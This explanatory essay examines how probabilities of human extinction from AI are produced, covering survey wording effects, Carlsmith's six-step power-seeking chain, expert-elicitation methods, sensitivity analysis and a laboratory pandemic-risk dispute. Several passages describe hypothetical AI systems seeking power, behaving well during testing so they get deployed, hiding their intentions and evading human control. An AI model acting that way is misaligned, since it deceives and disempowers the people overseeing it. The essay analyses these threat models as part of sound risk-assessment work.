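Even when a question specifies the event and the date, the form of the answer can change the result enormously. Alongside the XPT, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates, whom it recruited through Prolific, an online platform for survey participants. It first asked for percentages. It then went back to the same people and showed them eight or ten events with known low probabilities, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike. This time they had to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The medians were:

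| Extinction by 2100 | In percentages | As "1 in X", with examples | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| From AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

titotal quotes these results from the institute's report but then compares the 5 percent with the 1 in 30 million. The 5 percent is for any cause, and the 1 in 30 million is for AI alone.

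titotal's explanation is anchoring, the tendency of a number that people have just seen to pull their estimates towards it. In one experiment, people gave higher estimates of how many African countries were in the United Nations after a roulette wheel had landed on a high number. The lightning example could have pulled the graduates' answers down in the same way. But percentages could also have pulled them up, because the percentages people use in everyday life are nearly always between 1 and 100.

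The experiment can't separate these effects because the institute changed the form of the answer and added the examples at the same time. In later work, it removed the rarest examples from the list and found that several people had been choosing the lowest number available. Karger says they might be bad at judging small probabilities, or they might have meant only that the risk is very low.

The second set of answers isn't obviously better than the first. 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023) gives the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of the chance that an asteroid causes human extinction, about one in a million, which Ord means to cover a century. The graduates' estimate for all causes, 1 in 15 million, is a fifteenth of that. If Ord is even roughly right about asteroids, the graduates' estimate is too low, whatever one thinks about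 AI.

So the public doesn't seem to have a settled probability of extinction that a survey can collect, and other polls also suggest this. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* reports a median of 15 percent among American adults for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with the graduates' 2 percent, although both surveys asked for percentages. Rethink Priorities (2024), which ran that poll, says the most common answer was only about 1 percent. In an earlier poll, Rethink Priorities offered words instead of numbers and asked about the next ten years, and 66 percent of people chose "not at all likely".

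When Karger gave his interview in September 2024, the institute hadn't yet tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters. The effect on them would probably be smaller, because superforecasters have practice with probabilities and many experts already had a view. The superforecasters were also able to write very small percentages, since they gave one in a million for 2030. But the public's median for 2030 was also small, at 0.001 percent, and its answers for 2100 still fell sharply in the new format. Even a much weaker effect would matter. If the new format cut the AI experts' median by a factor of 600 instead of 600,000, their 3 percent would become 1 in 20,000.

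Some evidence suggests that experts are sensitive to wording in general. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, finds that different wordings produce substantially different results in expert surveys. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date for a 50 percent chance was 2098. The definitions differ somewhat, but AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is as large as 56 years.

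Published estimates can also anchor later ones. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that future forecasters may drift towards the XPT's medians, especially if a tournament rewards them for predicting each other's answers. Something similar may happen with AI systems. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. It cautions that their answers aren't independent judgements and probably echo published polls in the training data.

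Researchers can find out which way of asking works best by testing each one on rare events whose probabilities they already know. Karger demonstrated this in the interview by asking Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she raised her answer to 1 in 70,000, much closer to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. Karger's colleague Pavel Atanasov was leading a larger experiment like this, and early results suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers. But he had collected forecasts from only a few hundred people, and Karger didn't know whether the finding would hold up.

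## How a probability of extinction from AI is produced

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 published probabilities for 13 kinds of hazard. About 45 percent of the sources, including every one that discussed AI, relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to data, a model or an analytical argument.

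More elaborate estimates for AI have appeared since then. They still depend on judgement, but a reader can often see where it enters.

### Counting past cases

The simplest method is to find a base rate, or how often the outcome occurred in a reference class. The forecaster's main judgement is which cases to include. The count for human extinction is zero, but it would be zero whatever the true risk, because nobody survives an extinction to record it. The absence of past extinctions is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

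Beard and colleagues describe a suggestion by Gordon Woo, a specialist in catastrophe risk, that near misses can help estimate the probability of an event that has never been recorded. If asteroids of a certain size had a 0.4 percent chance of hitting the Earth each year, a hundred years of records would have a 67 percent chance of containing no hits, and counting only hits would then put the risk at zero. Counting the asteroids that passed close by would give a better estimate, because we can use geometry to work out roughly how many near misses to expect for each hit. Someone could count incidents in which AI systems evaded control, but nobody knows how many of those to expect for each catastrophe.

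A few philosophers have tried to get a starting figure without any evidence about particular hazards. They use the "doomsday argument", which treats you as a random member of the human race, past and future. You are then unlikely to be among the first 5 percent of everyone who will ever be born, so the people still to come probably number less than 19 times those born so far. Different versions of the argument give estimates ranging from a chance below 2.5 percent that humanity dies out in the next 5,100 years to a 20 percent chance that it does so within a century. Beard and colleagues rate the method very low for rigour, but they add that a starting figure matters more than usual here because forecasters have so little evidence with which to revise it.

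### Extrapolating from smaller events

Extrapolation works best for asteroid impacts. As Narayanan and Kapoor explain in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, researchers use the record of small impacts to work out how quickly impacts become rarer as their energy rises. They then estimate how much energy would cause a global catastrophe and extrapolate to find how often an impact that large should happen.

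Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, give the annual chance of an extinction-level impact as 1 in 10 million, which they derive from a 2004 paper by Chapman. That is about 1 in 100,000 per century, ten times Toby Ord's estimate of the chance that an asteroid causes human extinction. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, because some people might survive an "extinction-level" impact. Data on small impacts can't show how large an impact would kill everyone, so someone has to judge that.

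The asteroid estimate and titotal's figure for terrorism came from the same kind of extrapolation, but the asteroid estimate is more trustworthy. Physics determines how much energy an impact releases, and asteroids don't respond to what people do. Terrorists and governments react to each other, so there is much less reason to expect the curve of past death tolls to continue.

AI resembles terrorism more than asteroids in this respect. Beard and colleagues mention that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy tried extrapolating from past AI failures, but he didn't turn the result into a probability. Even with a long list of failures, he would have needed a reason to think that a chatbot's mistake and a loss of human control follow the same rule.

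The closest thing to a physical model is an estimate of how much computing power human-level AI would need. Some researchers assume it would need about as many computations as a human brain performs, a number they also have to estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these assumptions far shakier than the ones behind the asteroid figure. If the assumptions are right, they help predict when someone could build such a system, but not whether people would lose control of it.

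### Multiplying the steps of a chain

When an event has never happened, a forecaster can break the route to it into steps. She estimates the probability of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the results. Researchers have done this for the risk that experiments on flu viruses start a pandemic. A laboratory worker has to catch the virus, and then the laboratory's precautions have to fail. There are records of both kinds of accident, but Beard and colleagues found that two sets of researchers using the same simple model reached answers that differed by a factor of more than ten million.

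In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, built a chain of six steps about what he calls APS systems. These have advanced capabilities, meaning that they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They also make plans to achieve objectives, and understand what they could do with more power over people.

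In the table, each probability assumes that all the steps above it have happened. The last column is the running product.

| By 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Chain so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
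| Some systems in use do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is a probability of existential catastrophe, which includes outcomes where people lose power but survive. The probability of extinction by this route may therefore be much lower.

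### The evidence for each of Carlsmith's steps

Carlsmith relied on forecasts by his colleagues and others for the chance that someone can build APS systems by 2070. One was Ajeya Cotra's model, which starts from the computing power of the human brain and gives more than 65 percent for "transformative AI" by 2070. Another was a 2017 survey in which researchers gave a chance of over 30 or over 50 percent, depending on the wording, that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066. Researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey gave a 50 percent chance of this by 2042, which is a reason to raise Carlsmith's 65 percent, although they gave a much later date when asked about occupations.

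There is also more evidence about hacking, one of the capabilities on Carlsmith's list. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) cites cases from 2025 in which AI systems gave hackers meaningful help, though that is a lower bar than outperforming the best hackers.

Carlsmith thinks there will be strong incentives to build APS systems, mainly because planning is useful. A company that wants AI to run a business or design experiments probably wants a system that can plan. Systems might also learn to plan when nobody intended it. His main doubt is that people have often been wrong about which abilities a task requires. GPT-3, the language model he had in mind in 2021, could write text without any clear sign of planning. Perhaps collections of specialised systems will do most tasks instead.

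Developments since then mostly favour his expectation. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that risk assessments should cover a model together with its tools and surrounding software, and describes these systems as working in open-ended environments. Such systems are closer to an APS system than GPT-3 was, but a system can use tools without understanding how to gain power.

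Carlsmith seems least comfortable with the 40 percent for the difficulty of building safe systems. Developers select systems that score well on some measure of behaviour, without directly controlling or understanding what objectives the systems acquire. A system might behave well during testing so that people will deploy it. But it would do that only if it cared about what happened after deployment, and developers will be looking for this kind of deception. They may also have decades to improve their methods.

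*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) later restated this part of the argument as narrower claims, for example that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can test such claims, but a positive result wouldn't show whether 40 percent is right. Jackson and colleagues support the general worry but don't give a number for it. They say that how language models reach decisions is opaque and that these models can fail in ways that hide their errors.

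By the time the chain reaches $1 trillion of damage, unsafe systems are easier to build than safe ones and look attractive to use. Carlsmith expects the less careful companies to use them and the others to feel pressure to follow. Against that, he expects smaller accidents to come first and serve as warnings, and a trillion-dollar mistake would also hurt whoever made it. (He compares this to about six Hurricane Katrinas.)

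A large expert panel has since given some support to Carlsmith's worry about competition. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report a 16.6 percent chance that races between AI developers or states lead to catastrophic harm within five years. The panel's figure can't replace Carlsmith's, because "catastrophic" here can mean $100 billion of damage, a tenth of his threshold, and the harm needn't involve an AI system seeking power.

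Carlsmith doesn't assume that damage on this scale would lead to a permanent loss of power. After nuclear accidents, countries such as the United States cut back on nuclear energy, and people have mostly refrained from cloning humans. He thinks a bad enough AI accident could provoke a similar reaction. That reaction could come too late if AI systems were improving very quickly or hid their intentions until they were hard to stop.

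Jackson and colleagues note that 16 AI developers signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul, and that companies have since published safety frameworks. These frameworks typically require extra protections once a model passes a certain level of dangerous capability. Murray and colleagues point out that companies measure the capability and not the risk, so they can't say how much the protections reduce the risk.

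Carlsmith says he hasn't thought very much about the final 95 percent. Losing power might not be a catastrophe if the AI systems went on to create a good future, and some people expect any sufficiently intelligent system to discover what is right. He doubts this. If someone programs a system to lose at chess, making it more intelligent won't make it see that it ought to win. This step also depends on what someone considers a good future, so evidence about AI can only partly settle it, much as with GiveWell's moral weights.

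### What the multiplication adds

All six inputs are subjective probabilities, whereas GiveWell's calculation includes a measured effect. Readers can dispute each input separately. For example, someone who thinks safe systems will be easy to build can lower the 40 percent and recalculate the total.

The number of steps can affect the answer. Many people hesitate to give any claim more than about 90 percent, and ten steps at 90 percent each multiply to only 35 percent. Splitting an argument into more steps can therefore make its conclusion look unlikely even when each step is nearly certain. To check for this problem, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three steps, to which he gave 65, 35 and 20 percent. They multiply to 4.6 percent, close to his original answer. The check is weak, though, because he admits he was used to thinking in terms of the original six steps.

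The chain can also leave out routes to the same outcome, such as a system that seeks power without meeting the definition of an APS system. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He also reports that his central estimate varies between about 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he has been thinking about. His low and high inputs give totals from about 1 to 40 percent.

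In May 2022 he added a note saying his estimate had risen to more than 10 percent. The note doesn't give new probabilities for the six steps. Raising both of the 40 percent figures to 57 percent would double the estimate, but so would many other changes, and a reader can't tell which he had in mind.

### Models with measured parts

Engineers who assess nuclear reactors also break a disaster into parts, but they can measure many of the parts. In a fault tree, they start with the failure they fear, such as damage to the reactor core, and work backwards to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Suppose the core overheats only if two pumps fail, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that both pumps fail is 1 in 10,000. If one power cut can stop both pumps, the chance can be much higher. A Bayesian network is a similar diagram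 that can represent such connections, and analysts can update it as evidence comes in.

Jackson and colleagues trace this approach to a 1975 study of reactor safety. The approach works well when engineers can list the ways a machine might fail, which they can't yet do for general-purpose AI. Researchers have therefore begun with narrower harms, especially cyberattacks.

The most detailed attempt comes from SaferAI, a research group that works on AI risk management, where Murray and colleagues built models of nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attacks each one attempts per year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage a successful attack does. In an invented example, 100 groups each try ten attacks a year, 5 percent of the attacks succeed and each success does $1 million of damage, for a total of $50 million a year. If AI let the groups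 try twice as often and succeed 6 percent of the time, the total would be $120 million.

The team first estimated each input for a world with little or no use of AI, from threat reports and past cases, and had a specialist review the results. It then used two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, which test how well AI systems carry out security tasks. Experts estimated, as ranges, how much each input would change if attackers had a system that could do tasks of a given difficulty. A computer repeatedly drew values from those ranges to produce a range for the total damage.

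The benchmark scores are measured, and the inputs for the case without AI draw on data about real attacks, but the link between a benchmark score and real damage is a judgement. Nine cybersecurity experts made that judgement for one of the nine kinds of attack. For the other eight, the team used language models to simulate experts, and asked a human expert to look for implausible answers. Where the team could compare the two sets of estimates, those from the language models put total risk lower than the human experts' did, and with more confidence.

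*Scalable Delphi* (2026) also tests language models as a substitute for expert panels. It cites earlier work in which language models' ratings of future scenarios correlated only moderately with people's. Using models makes the method cheaper, but that doesn't help if their judgements are poor.

In seven of the nine cases, the modeled expected damage was higher with the AI systems available at the time than without them. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't go above 100 percent. They also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. They published the numbers so that other experts could say which ones were wrong.

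### Why these models stop short of extinction

Data becomes scarce quickly as harms get more severe. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts cyberattacks, for which experts can consult decades of incident records, with biological attacks, for which they mostly have to reason about events that have never happened. Some researchers have still produced estimates for biological attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes work on how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would become if AI helped more science students make a virus as complex as influenza. Such an epidemic could be terrible but still fall far short of extinction, leaving nearly everyone alive.

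A model of cyberattacks also needs events that happen repeatedly. For ransomware, a researcher can ask how many groups attempt attacks each year and what share of them succeed. There is no comparable yearly number for attempts by AI systems to take over the world. A researcher could extend the range of damage in a cyber model until it included everyone's death, but this would repeat the mistake in titotal's terrorism example.

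Checking the result is harder too. If a cyber model predicts that damage will rise tenfold and the yearly figures stay flat, its builders know that something is wrong. Murray and colleagues say in the methodology paper that data on harm from AI are too scarce for much of this checking even now. They designed their method to cover loss of control as well, but have tested it mainly on cyberattacks. They don't claim that it works for diffuse harms that build up over time. Some XPT forecasters with high estimates expected harm of this kind, with people gradually handing over control.

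Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts on how to improve such models. They limited their paper to catastrophic misuse and some parts of loss of control, and describe most work on catastrophic AI risk as still qualitative. One framework they discuss, by Wisakanto and colleagues, extends to global catastrophes. Assessors using it choose among bands of likelihood that each span orders of magnitude, and they record their assumptions. This is more systematic than asking someone for a percentage, but assessors still have to judge which band is right.

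### Asking experts in a structured way

Since judgement is unavoidable, researchers have looked for better ways to collect it. The RAND Corporation developed one, the Delphi method, in the 1950s. Experts answer the same questions in several rounds, and after each round a facilitator shows them an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them. Experts with extreme answers have to defend them, and everyone can then revise. A variant called IDEA lets the experts argue directly before giving their final answers in private, and doesn't push them towards agreement.

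Saeri and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study in late 2025, in which 272 experts assessed 24 risks from AI. The panel judged AI systems with dangerous capabilities the most likely to cause catastrophic harm within five years, with a probability of 21.5 percent. The researchers had asked the experts to assume that governments and companies would take no new measures against AI risks.

That figure is for catastrophe rather than extinction, for which people quote a similar 20 percent. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused at least one million deaths (about one in 8,000 people alive), $100 billion of losses, or severe damage to democracy. Saeri and colleagues give a 95 percent confidence interval of 16.9 to 26.4 percent, which reflects how much the experts differed but not the possibility that most of them are wrong in the same direction. The researchers describe the results as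 a summary of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies.

Multiplying averages of expert answers along a chain can also give odd results. Suppose three experts put the chance that someone builds superintelligent AI at 90, 50 and 10 percent, and the chance that it then kills everyone at 10, 40 and 90 percent, respectively. The medians are 50 and 40 percent, which multiply to 20 percent. But multiplying each expert's own two answers gives 9, 20 and 9 percent, and the median of those is 9 percent. A chain built from survey medians can therefore produce a number that most of the experts would reject.

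Roger Cooke's method asks experts test questions with answers that he knows or can easily find out, and gives the most weight to those who do best. Suppose one expert puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent and another at 20 percent. A plain average gives 10.5 percent. If the first expert does much better on the test and gets 90 percent of the weight, the weighted average is 2.9 percent, and if the second does, it is 18.1 percent.

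Several studies have found that Cooke's weighting beats a plain average. For extinction, however, it is hard to choose a test for weighting the experts. An expert might be good at predicting next year's AI systems, but Beard and colleagues see no obvious way to tell whether that expert would also be good at predicting the distant future. The weights would then change the estimate a lot, for reasons that might have nothing to do with extinction.

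### How the methods compare

Beard and colleagues rated ten methods on how well they use evidence, how well they handle uncertainty, how useful their results are and how easily a small research group could apply them. These ratings are also informal judgements.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Usefulness | Ease of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday argument and similar | Very low | Very low | Very low | High |
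| Extrapolation and simple chains | Low | Low | Low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | Low | High |
| Surveys of opinion | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Weighting experts | Low to medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Delphi and similar | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | Low |
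| Bayesian networks | Medium to high | High | Medium | Low |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | High | Very low |

(Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, have the particular problem that nobody can collect on a bet that humanity dies out.)

Carlsmith's estimate, published a year later, combines a simple chain with one person's opinion, and both methods score badly. But Beard and colleagues also complained that forecasters rarely set out their reasoning clearly enough for others to challenge it, and Carlsmith sets out his at length. Beard and colleagues thought Delphi studies deserved much wider use, especially for AI. They also found that people who study existential risk often keep citing poor estimates when better ones exist.

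The risk analyst Seth Baum summarises his reply in GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. He says that the methods that give the best results are generally the hardest to use. He adds that an analyst must estimate both the probability of an event such as nuclear war and how likely it is to be bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe. Because a good estimate takes so much work, Baum thinks it is mainly worth making when the number could change a decision.

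Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted that there tends to be a trade-off between rigour and ease of use, but argued that researchers could easily improve both. In their original review, they suggested that researchers write down the reasons for a number and say how uncertain it is, which takes little extra effort. They think people avoid this mainly to protect their reputations, because admitting uncertainty makes a forecaster look less credible and showing her reasoning makes it easier for others to find mistakes.

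## How weak inputs change the result

Beard and colleagues advise forecasters to write down how uncertain each input is. A forecaster who does this can calculate how uncertain her answer is, instead of assuming that garbage in gives garbage out. If she multiplies the inputs, that uncertainty depends heavily on whether their errors tend to go in the same direction.

Suppose an estimate multiplies six inputs, and the true value of each probably lies between a third of the best guess and three times that guess. If a single mistake has made all six inputs three times too high, the answer is 3⁶, or 729, times too high. If the errors are independent, some inputs will be too high and others too low, so the errors will partly cancel.

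To see how much they cancel, take logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Independent errors then combine by their squares: you square each one, add the squares and take the square root. For inputs uncertain by factors k₁, k₂ and so on, the answer is uncertain by a factor of

exp(√((ln k₁)² + (ln k₂)² + …))

If six inputs are each uncertain by a factor of 3, each error is about 1.1 on a natural log scale. Together they combine to 1.1 × √6, or about 2.7, which is a factor of about 15. The same calculation gives a factor of 1.7 for four inputs that are each uncertain by a factor of 1.3. Even if those four errors all went in the same direction, the answer would be wrong by less than a factor of 3.

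Independent errors combine by adding their squares, so the most uncertain input can matter more than all the others combined. For the nets in Ituri, making all seven inputs pessimistic raised the cost per life tenfold. If their errors are independent, the cost is uncertain by a factor of only about three, and most of that comes from the malaria death rate. Knowing the death rate exactly would bring the factor below two, while knowing the other six inputs exactly would only bring it down to about two and a half.

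titotal gives this sort of multiplication as one reason why estimates of existential risk differ so much. If you multiply many values with independent errors, the result tends to follow a lognormal distribution, in which the possible answers can range over many orders of magnitude.

### Which steps of the AI chain matter most

Varying the odds is easier than varying the probability, because a probability can't be higher than 100 percent. Carlsmith's 65 percent, for example, can't be three times too low. A probability of 80 percent means odds of 4 to 1. Doubling the odds gives 8 to 1, or 89 percent, and halving them gives 2 to 1, or 67 percent.

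Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to about 5 percent. Doubling the odds at every step raises the result to about 18 percent, and halving them lowers it to about 0.9 percent. No step moves by more than about 17 percentage points, but the highest result is twenty times the lowest. If the errors are independent, errors of the same size give a smaller range, from about 2 to 9 percent.

Changing one input at a time to see how far the answer moves is a simple form of sensitivity analysis. The table does this for Carlsmith's chain. (The calculations aren't Carlsmith's. APS systems are the capable, planning AI systems that his argument is about.)

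| Step | Carlsmith's probability | Answer if the odds halve | Answer if the odds double | Answer if the step is certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can build APS systems by 2070 | 65% | 3.8% | 6.2% | 7.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 4.3% | 5.7% | 6.4% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 3.2% | 7.3% | 12.8% |
| Some cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 3.8% | 6.2% | 7.9% |
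| Nearly all of humanity loses power | 40% | 3.2% | 7.3% | 12.8% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.4% |

The two steps at 40 percent matter most, so a critic who wants to change the answer should usually start there. The last step matters least, but only if the reader roughly accepts Carlsmith's 95 percent. A reader who gave it 10 percent would get an answer of about 0.5 percent.

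The last column shows a limit on how much one step can raise the answer. Changing a 40 percent step can multiply the answer by at most 2.5, which happens if we become certain of it. But one step can lower the answer by any factor. If someone shows that one of the 40 percent steps has only a 1 percent chance, the answer falls to 0.13 percent.

The errors in this chain probably aren't independent, because one mistaken belief can affect several steps. Someone who underestimates how well AI systems can deceive people will probably also underestimate how hard it is to make them safe, how much damage they do, and how likely people are to fail to stop them.

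### Two estimates of one laboratory risk

Some virologists create strains of bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets. In the dispute about these experiments, two risk estimates differ by a factor of more than ten million, which shows how much uncertain inputs can change a result.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the yearly chance that a laboratory causes a pandemic by multiplying two probabilities. American records for 2004 to 2010 listed four infections among staff at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2 percent per laboratory per year. They put the chance that such an infection then spreads around the world at 5 to 60 percent. The product is roughly 0.01 to 0.1 percent per laboratory per year.

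Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, started from the same records and used the same two steps. He concluded that an infection in his own Rotterdam laboratory, which does these experiments, would spread to other people less than once in 33 billion years. The table lists the changes he made to the calculation. The factors in the first two rows are worked out from his figures.

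| What Fouchier changed | Reduction in risk | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Counted at most one infection, because none of the recorded ones involved a virus | 4 times | The same records |
| Counted ten people with access, when the average laboratory had about 34 | 3.4 times | The same records |
| Sealed cabinets, extra training and working in pairs | 10 times | Assumed |
| Vaccinated staff | 2.9 times | Studies of the general population |
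| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 times | Studies of patients |
| Infected staff would give off less virus | 100 times | Assumed, with some studies cited |
| Quarantine after any exposure | 100 times | Contacts fall from about 100 to one or none |
| The virus has adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 times | Assumed |

The changes in the first five rows make an infection about 2,000 times less likely, and those in the last three make an infection about 20,000 times less likely to spread. Together they reduce the estimated risk by a factor of about 40 million. None of the changes looks outrageous by itself, and Fouchier calls his estimate conservative.

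In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) dispute nearly every row. They say Fouchier had no data to support the factor of 10 for safety measures or the factor of 100 for quarantine. They think a vaccinated and treated worker would be 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times. If you remove the first two factors and use 8 for the third, the two estimates are only about 3,000 times apart.

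They also object to treating a lack of recorded virus infections as evidence of very low risk. If no accident has happened in a given number of laboratory-years, a standard rule puts the upper limit for the yearly rate at 3 divided by that number. Here the limit is 3 in 2,044, or 0.15 percent, barely below the 0.2 percent they started with. They add that many workers in the original records already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so Fouchier counted some of this protection twice. Klotz (2015) also considers Fouchier's infection rate too low and points to a long history of escapes from other laboratories.

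Lipsitch and Inglesby's most important objection is that several of the protections could fail together. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff moved dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they wrongly believed it was safe. The people who received it wouldn't have had the right vaccine, and nobody would have known to treat or quarantine them. If just one infection in a hundred happened this way, and each of those had a 30 percent chance of spreading, those cases alone would make the average chance that an infection spreads 0.3 percent, a hundred times Fouchier's highest figure. The 30 percent is Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest figure, halved because the virus has adapted to ferrets.

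Fouchier was right that an average American laboratory isn't a good guide to his own. Lipsitch and Inglesby had said in their first paper that better containment, vaccination and the difference between ferrets and people might make their estimate too high. The risk in Rotterdam could well have been below 0.01 percent per year, but showing that it was millions of times lower takes much stronger evidence.

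A later assessment by Gryphon Scientific was much closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate than to Fouchier's. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that Gryphon put the yearly chance of an accidental pandemic from all such research in the United States at 0.002 to 0.1 percent. That range covers a whole country, so it isn't directly comparable with an estimate for one laboratory. But the combined risk from a hundred laboratories, using Fouchier's highest figure for each, would still be thousands of times lower than the bottom of Gryphon's range.

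### Extending a curve beyond its data

A calculation can also go wrong when nearly all of its data are good. For example, titotal extrapolated from terrorist attacks to human extinction and got a 3 in a billion chance. The weak input was the assumption that the curve for recorded attacks continues far beyond the deadliest of them.

The curve is a power law, so attacks become rarer by the same factor each time the number of deaths rises tenfold. That factor depends on the curve's exponent, which titotal reports varied between 1.5 and 3 over the fifty years of data. Raising it from 1.5 to 3 makes attacks a further 32 times rarer, approximately, for each tenfold rise in deaths. Over the seven tenfold rises between the recorded attacks and extinction, that multiplies to a factor of about 30 billion. The choice of years could therefore change the answer far more than any error in counting the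 dead.

titotal expects that a similar curve for deaths caused by AI would give a very low probability of extinction, if there were enough deaths to draw one. But it would describe the AI systems that exist now, and people are worried about future ones.

For some questions, common sense limits how wrong a guess can be. In titotal's example, someone who has no idea of Tanzania's population still knows that it is more than ten thousand and less than a billion or so, a range of about five orders of magnitude. A small probability has no such lower limit, so a forecaster whose method is wrong could give an answer a million times too low and be unable to tell from the question itself.

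### When a chain gives too low an answer

In 2015, two months after Donald Trump entered the race for the Republican presidential nomination, the forecaster Nate Silver gave him a 2 percent chance of winning it. As titotal recounts, Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive and gave him a 50 percent chance at each, which gives a combined chance of 1.6 percent.

Trump won the nomination. That doesn't prove Silver's 2 percent estimate was bad, because an event with a 2 percent chance sometimes happens. But Silver later acknowledged that the number had been far too low. titotal thinks Silver probably went wrong by ignoring the connections between the stages.

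Suppose a candidate must survive six stages and is equally likely to be strong, with a 90 percent chance of surviving each stage, or weak, with a 10 percent chance. If nobody can tell which, the probability of surviving the first stage is 50 percent. But a candidate who survives that stage is probably strong, so the chance of surviving the second is 82 percent. The chance of surviving all six is about 27 percent, which is 17 times the result of using 50 percent for every stage.

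Carlsmith avoids this mistake in principle, because each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier steps have happened, but this is hard to do properly in practice. To answer the fifth question, he has to imagine that AI systems have already done over $1 trillion of damage and consider what that implies about everyone's ability to control them. If he keeps picturing the world as it is today, his estimate will probably be too low.

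The way a forecaster sets up the chain can also favour one conclusion. Suppose she gives about 60 percent to any claim she finds hard to judge. If she lists six things that must all go wrong for AI to cause a catastrophe, she gets a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. If she lists six things that must all go right to prevent one, she gets a 5 percent chance of avoiding it, and so a 95 percent chance of catastrophe. Some critics of Carlsmith's approach think a single chain leading to disaster makes the risk look too small, because AI could cause a catastrophe in many separate ways.

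Estimates built from a chain of steps can still be useful. titotal points out that presidential candidates must survive many stages to win a nomination, and that ignoring those stages would have led people to overestimate earlier outsiders such as Herman Cain. Listing the steps can also correct a number that is too high. titotal quotes a forum post which claimed that it would be overconfident to put the chance of someone deliberately steering an asteroid into the Earth this century below 1 in 10,000. But someone who wanted to kill billions this way would need a very expensive space programme, help from dozens or hundreds of people, and very accurate aim. Given these requirements, a much lower probability seems reasonable.

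### Averaging uncertain probabilities

So far each step has had a single best guess. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates asked what happens when people disagree widely about the steps, and concluded that the risk is probably much lower than most people in the field believe.

Bates surveyed 42 people with an interest in AI risk. They gave probabilities for each step in a version of Carlsmith's chain that assumes someone has built artificial general intelligence. The chain ends with an out-of-control system permanently taking power from humanity. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7 percent. When Bates asked for the probability of the whole chain directly, the average was 23.2 percent.

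Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one took, for each step, one respondent's answer at random and multiplied these answers together. About half of the results were below 3 percent, while about one in twenty was 50 percent or higher. Bates summarised the results with a geometric mean, an average that very low values pull down strongly, and got 1.6 percent.

Most of the results are low because a single low answer makes the product small. In Bates's example, four steps at 60 percent and one at 10 percent multiply to about 1 percent, even if the sixth step is certain. This effect depends on people disagreeing a lot. When Bates varied each of Carlsmith's own probabilities by no more than 1 percent, the simulations produced almost the same result as Carlsmith's.

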